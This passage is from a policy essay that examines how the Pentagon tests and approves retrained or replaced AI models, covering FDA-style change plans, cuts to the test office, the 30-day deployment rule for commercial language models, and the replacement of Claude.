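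A developer can still replace a fixed model by retraining it on the ground and seeking approval for the new version. Most medical models do not learn in use either, and *AEGIS* describes those on the market as generally locked. The main difference is that under the aviation approach the authority examines the evidence before release, while under an FDA plan the manufacturer does so and keeps the records. The authority's review gives every version a second check but slows each update, and the delay is easier to accept for an airliner than for a drone whose targets change their appearance every few weeks.

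### Arguments that developers renew

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI, propose a more flexible form of approval in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Each programme would write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. The programme would break the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Before fielding the system, it would also write rules for handling later changes, including retraining. It would then reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unforeseen risk.

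For the vehicle detector, the smaller claims might be that the model finds enough vehicles in all four groups, that nobody has tampered with the training photographs, and that crews notice and reject wrong labels. Retraining clearly calls for new evidence on the first two. The third may need it too, even though the crews and the screen are the same, because the crews were tested on the old version's mistakes and the new version makes different ones. If the old model marked palm trees as people and the new one marks ambulances as trucks, the exercise may be very weak evidence that crews will reject the new model's mistakes. An explicit argument does not solve this problem, but it makes testers more likely to notice it.

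The framework leaves the hardest decisions to each programme, because Kapusta and colleagues set no level of performance or risk that a system must reach and do not define a major change. A programme in a hurry could call every retraining minor. FDA's plans leave less room for this, because the manufacturer and an outside agency agree on the pass mark before the new version exists. The two methods could be combined by using an FDA-style plan as the part of the assurance case that deals with retraining.

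*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) suggests dividing the approval itself, with separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model. The researchers applied the scheme to a malware detector to see whether the detector could withstand attackers who disguise their code. The training data passed because the researchers found no poisoned examples in it. The training process failed because it included neither of two protective techniques. The model also failed, missing every disguised sample.

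If developers retrained such a model by the same method, the certificate for the process might remain valid, but the data and the model would need new certificates. This would save some work, but the example also shows that clean training data guarantees little. Anisetti and colleagues want certification to continue throughout a model's life and to guide how developers change it. They describe their scheme as a first step and do not work out how often to renew each certificate.

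### What would carry over to weapons

Such a plan would improve the Pentagon's approval of autonomous weapons. Under the current directive, an approval could cover a drone whose developers will retrain its model "as needed", which sets no real limit. With a plan attached, the approval would cover only versions that were retrained on specified kinds of data and passed specified tests. Any other version would go back to the senior officials. Crews would also benefit if developers followed the FDA's advice to device manufacturers and told them what has changed and how well the current version performs.

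The first difficulty with approving a retraining plan for military models is that an enemy may change in ways the developer did not anticipate. Patients and scanners change too, but an enemy deliberately alters the appearance of its trucks to fool the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a November 2026 paper on a European proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices, notes that they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

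An army could plan for some surprises by approving a procedure instead of a fixed list. If units reported a new disguise, for example, the testers would collect 500 photographs of it and add them as a fifth group with the same pass mark. Collecting the photographs could take weeks, during which the old version would stay in service.

If a new version fails its tests, a hospital can safely keep the old one as long as it still works about as well as it did last month. In war, the old version may already be useless, so a military plan needs other options, such as switching the model off or requiring a person to confirm each target. To let the army respond quickly, the plan could also allow a senior official to release the new version to one unit for a few weeks, with the failed result on record.

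Secrecy would also make a military plan harder for outsiders to check. FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes and tests, and outside researchers have used these summaries to find what is missing. An army that published its test groups would reveal to the enemy which conditions it had not tested. Reviewers with security clearances could examine the plan instead, but there would be fewer of them, and the programme might choose them. Secrecy also has an advantage, because a government that collects its own combat photographs can more easily keep a test set from its contractors.

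Armies also have fewer reliable labels than medical researchers. Surgeons had taken tissue from 284 of the 300 patients in the Fibresolve study, so the researchers could check most of the program's answers against strong evidence. After an air strike, there may be nobody on the ground to establish what the target was. To test for rare and dangerous mistakes, such as striking an ambulance, testers would have to stage many of the photographs, and a model might do better on those than on photographs from the front.

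The last difference is that the Pentagon needs the weapons it approves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits FDA with strong powers to correct mistakes, including recalls, required monitoring after release and orders to modify a device. FDA can use these powers against a company without losing anything it needs for its own work. Withdrawing a faulty model may leave troops without a weapon, so Pentagon officials will be under pressure to lower the pass mark instead.

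Some of that pressure is legitimate, but the plan should not let the programme seeking the update change the pass mark on its own. The FDA treats a change to a plan as a reason for a new application, and the Pentagon could likewise require someone outside the programme to approve any change. The test office has the expertise to do this, but it would need the power to refuse changes.

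## The 30-day rule for new AI models and the smaller test office

In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, cut most of the test office's civilian posts, which left it poorly equipped to take on new powers in 2026. In January 2026 he told the Pentagon to prepare to deploy new commercial AI models, mainly large language models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, within 30 days of their public release. The developers decide when to retrain or replace these models, so the Pentagon has to evaluate new versions whose timing and contents it does not control.

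### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth directed the test office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" immediately and cut its workforce, according to GAO. He expected to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes him as saying he did this because some of the office's work did not "support operational agility or resource efficiency" and affected how quickly the Pentagon could deploy the best systems.

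The table combines GAO's figures for the authorised civilian posts in each unit with the totals that Military Times reported:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
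| Other or unassigned | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

Most of the 37 other posts probably belonged to two closed directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies. Hegseth also cut all but one of the office's senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. The contractors probably account for most of the planned saving, since even at $250,000 a year each, 96 civilian posts would cost only $24 million. The office may therefore have lost more analysts than the table shows.

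In its 2026 review, GAO found that the remaining staff were each responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Some of the 92 programmes that left the oversight list in fiscal 2025 had finished testing and others had merged or ended, so not all of the removals reflect the cuts. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from 2.1. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops, but it did not identify a case of this happening.

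Seniority mattered as well as staff numbers. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals. In a letter about the cuts, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that senior civilians had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A general may find it easier to ignore a critical report when a junior official writes it.

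In November 2025, Hegseth said that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This position is coherent if delays lead to more deaths than defects do. But operational tests are one of the main ways to measure operational risk, so running fewer of them makes it harder to know whether that risk has fallen.

### The AI strategy of 9 January 2026

In a memorandum signed by Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, to agree on a schedule with vendors so that the Pentagon can field their newest models within 30 days of public release. The order requires the CDAO to make fast deployment possible and does not set a legal deadline for every model. But the ability to deploy within 30 days is a primary criterion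 for future purchases, so a vendor whose models needed 60 days would be at a disadvantage.

The strategy launched seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions. Another, GenAI.mil, is a portal that gives the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project had six months to give users a first demonstration, and the CDAO must report monthly on how fast the projects deploy their systems.

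Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions, and said these would largely decide future funding. He did not specifically ask how often each system is wrong. The measure of mission impact could reflect errors, but usage could rise even while a model misleads its users.

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they hinder rapid experimentation and fielding. Other blockers include security approvals, contracting and hiring. In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

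In the strategy's most disputed sentence, Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. In AI research, the word means that a model does what its developers and users intend, but in an office memo it could also mean agreement between departments. Hegseth may have been accepting that some models will behave in unintended ways, or telling officials not to wait until everyone agrees. In either case, he set no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

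Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had already promoted rapid adoption of commercial models. The 2026 strategy is more specific about how to do this and omits any mention of ethical use.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth authorized a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, to waive "non-statutory requirements". The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and has also overseen the CDAO since August 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. One official is therefore responsible both for delivering new models quickly and for the board that can waive tests that delay them.

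The strategy does not list the requirements that the board may waive. The table applies its wording to the main tests and reviews:

| Test or review | Basis | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational and live-fire tests of a major programme before full production | Statute | No |
| Operational test of a smaller programme | Policy, unless the test office designates the programme as major | Usually |
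| New operational test when a weapon in full production gets an update | Policy | Yes |
| Hidden test set for an AI model | Manual 5000.101 | Yes |
| Testing and senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |
| Authority to operate on a network | Mostly policy, under a general legal duty to secure systems | In part |

Nearly all the rules on changing models are in the part the board can waive. Even for a major weapon, only department policy requires another test if developers retrain its recognition model after full production begins.

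The statutory tests probably apply to only a small minority of the Pentagon's AI systems. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, but there is no public count of how many belong to major programmes. A commercial language model is unlikely to qualify on its own. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) puts the contract that Anthropic, Claude's developer, won in July 2025 at $200 million, a fifth of the $1 billion development threshold for major programmes. The definition of a major programme also excludes the software pathway. A language model would normally face a statutory operational test only if it were part of a major weapon or if the test office designated its programme as major.

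The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has waived any test requirements or has mostly dealt with contracts and paperwork.

### From public release to a classified network

Before a company releases a language model, it typically tests the model's general abilities and checks for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon. These tests may not fully apply to the version the military uses. Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for use on the military's unclassified systems. A model without those safeguards can answer requests the public version would refuse, so the vendor would have to test it again in that form.

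The Pentagon then examines security. Software that handles sensitive but unclassified data needs clearance at Impact Level 5, a standard for cloud systems. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Classified networks require further reviews, and in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass them. These checks help keep secrets from leaking, but like continuous authorization at a software factory, they do not show whether a model summarises an intelligence report correctly.

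Less is known about how the Pentagon checks the models' answers. The test office's AI manual excludes generative AI, so testers have no detailed binding rules to follow. The best public account is The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story about trials that began in March. The Pentagon asked 25 "power users" across five theatre commands to try models from OpenAI and Google. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and users got better results when they adapted the prompts to each model. A senior official declined to share any measurements.

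This trial shows reasonably well which software experienced staff like, but it is a weak test of accuracy. If two models were equally good and each user was equally likely to choose either, the 25 users would split 17 to 8 or more unevenly about one time in nine. Users may also prefer the model that writes more confidently. To measure errors, testers would need questions with known answers, and it is unclear whether the trial included any.

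Kane and Chaudhry think such measurements are essential because reliability varies widely between tasks. They cite an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But the wide range is a good reason to test a new model on the tasks that military staff will give it instead of relying on an overall score.

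### Replacing Claude

In early 2026 Claude was the only language model on the military's classified systems. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but the January strategy called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the broader term within three days. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "supply chain risk". On 6 March the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

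The dispute was about the contract, not a failed test, but it also revealed a practical weakness. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, had warned Hegseth that the Pentagon might depend on one software provider without an alternative. On 1 May the department signed agreements with other companies to put their AI on classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry count an increase from one vendor to eight, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counts seven agreements. The two counts agree if the eight include Anthropic.

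Installing another model is quick. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on classified networks, says it is "simple to swap out the models". The Pentagon's security reviews take longer, and so does rebuilding whatever staff have connected to the old model. Capacity reported that Pentagon users expected the whole replacement to take up to 18 months, three times the period the department had allowed. Some units moved at once. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in the Maven Smart System.

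Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worries about a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in the early stages. Staff who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check. With another vendor's model, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the ones the new model makes.

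Suppose Claude often misreads dates in intelligence reports but gets place names right, and its replacement does the opposite. An analyst who checks every date and no place names will catch nearly all of Claude's errors and almost none of the replacement's. The two models could score the same on a test of 1,000 reports, yet the switch would let many more mistakes through. Differential testing could show users where the two models differ, but the Pentagon has not said whether it did any.

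The consequences depend on what the software can do. Kahn described Claude's military role as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent, with no connection that would let it fire a weapon. Staff therefore have a chance to catch a wrong answer, but they are less likely to catch it when the answer is a list of targets and they have little time to check it, as during the war with Iran.

Anthropic's challenge was still in the courts in November. In late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against the company were illegal. On 25 September an appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one in a case about a procurement security law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so. If Anthropic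 wins and Claude returns, the Pentagon will presumably install a newer version than the one it removed, and users' experience with the old version will only partly apply.

### Speed and assurance in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that it works. Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", but they must also carry out "rigorous" testing and ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, where retrained image classifiers differed most from one another in experiments.

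Under one clause of the memorandum, no company may "materially modify" an AI system that American personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that runs a model on its own servers could otherwise replace it overnight under the same name. Users would notice at most that some answers had changed, and the test results would describe a model no longer in use. The clause therefore helps keep the tested version fixed between approvals, although the memorandum does not define which modifications are material.

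The memorandum also limits the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the Pentagon's own rules but presumably not a presidential instruction to test. The board could still waive a particular test, because the memorandum does not specify how much testing is enough.

Trump gave the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Agency (NSA) until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may remain secret. The White House also asked for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not make any office responsible for assurance or direct funding to it. Their objection is somewhat too harsh, since the NSA and others received specific tasks. But applying a test method to every new model is much more work than writing one, and the memorandum does not assign that work to any particular office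 or mention the test office.

The 30-day deployment deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline to NSPM-11, but the memorandum's published text contains no such deadline. It gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt models from several vendors.

Two former officials read the memorandum more favourably in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, believes it requires both speed and safeguards and brings testing inside the government. Under Biden, a civilian standards agency had tested leading models on a voluntary basis. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy but doubts the administration will carry out the parts about accountability.

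### Has the Pentagon met the 30-day target?

There is no official tally of how long new models take to reach military users, but the dates for the GenAI.mil portal suggest that the Pentagon was far from a 30-day routine in the portal's first eight months. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In January Hegseth said that xAI's Grok would go live "later this month". In June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), which made Grok seven months late and ChatGPT nearly two.

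The 30-day target runs from the public release of a particular model, so these delays don't directly show whether the Pentagon met it. It is unclear which versions of Grok and ChatGPT the Pentagon installed. If ChatGPT arrived with a model that OpenAI had released in August, that model met the target even though the product was late. Adding a company for the first time also takes more work than updating a model from a company that the Pentagon has already cleared. Later updates may be much faster, so the release dates of the models on the portal in 2027 will be a better test.

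Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had also missed its July deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations and had made no statement about their status. Adoption of GenAI.mil went better. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by the beginning of July, more than half of the people it is meant to serve.

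The cuts at the test office could have done little to speed this up. Security testing took months, according to Tucker, and there is no sign that ChatGPT or Grok was waiting for an operational test. Faster security reviews will do far more than a smaller test office to help Hegseth get models within 30 days.

### Old models and missing evaluators

Supporters of the strategy have a good case against much of the delay. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Language models improve so quickly that a six-month review may leave staff using a model that makes more mistakes than the one they are waiting for. Michael expects vendors to match Anthropic's best models every month or two. The argument about the harm from delay therefore applies to office software as well as weapons.

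Some reviews also repeat work. Hegseth's strategy promotes "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts a security approval from another. If five commands each spend two months examining the same model on similar networks, four of those reviews may add almost nothing. Skipping those four would save time and lose little, as long as the first review was careful and the other commands use the model in the same way. Kane and Chaudhry agree that removing such barriers was long overdue.

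They disagree with the strategy about what should replace the barriers. The Pentagon let in more vendors without a matching increase in the staff, equipment or legal expertise to evaluate their models. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust and work around a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. GenAI.mil's growth gives little sign of this so far, but writing a travel request with a model requires much less trust in it than choosing a target does.

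A basic evaluation of every new model would not need a large organisation. Suppose that five vendors each release a model every two months, which makes 30 a year. For each model, testers check ten common military tasks with 400 questions per task, enough to measure accuracy on each to within about five percentage points:

30 models × 10 tasks × 400 questions = 120,000 answers a year

Checking 120,000 answers at two minutes each would take 4,000 hours, or a little more than two people's full-time work for a year. Writing good questions would take longer, especially from secret material, and testers would have to keep the questions from the vendors. The results would also not show how tired staff use a wrong answer during a war. But an evaluation on this scale would fit comfortably within 30 days, so the deadline does not rule out measuring accuracy.

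The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is meant to build trust in AI through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", according to GAO. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, but the CDAO had filled only three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) says the CDAO is unlikely to fill the rest during its reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

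GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one use of AI each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards doing so, so some oversight remains. But the Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their models. Ten examples cannot represent all 378 uses, but both problems would make it harder to evaluate a new commercial model within a month.

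### Pace or decision?

Hegseth cut the test office more than seven months before he issued the 30-day rule, and he gave efficiency and redundant work as his reasons. The office therefore did not shrink because new versions arrived faster than its staff could examine them. The January strategy explicitly listed testing as a blocker and allowed a board to waive the department's requirements. Hegseth made these decisions openly and had the authority to make them, and Congress can question him about them.

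The Pentagon's Responsible AI council, which brings together officials from across the department, is a better example of gradual erosion. Nobody abolished it, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary of GAO's findings, it stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped solve. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet, so it could lapse again.

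The two causes can reinforce each other. With eight vendors and a 30-day target, a small staff has less time for each model, and officials may come to accept a security clearance and favourable comments from users as sufficient evidence. They could then stop measuring accuracy without ever deciding to. There is no public evidence that this has become normal practice, but the 25-user trial, whose results are unpublished, is not reassuring.

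Some of the damage is easy to reverse. The test office has already regained 15 of the posts it lost, and the Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. Congress could also write some of the tests for AI into law so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. Nguyen wants Congress to do this for the assurance measures in NSPM-11 and to fund independent evaluation. The funding matters as much as the law, because a mandatory test without enough testers would either delay every new model or become a formality.
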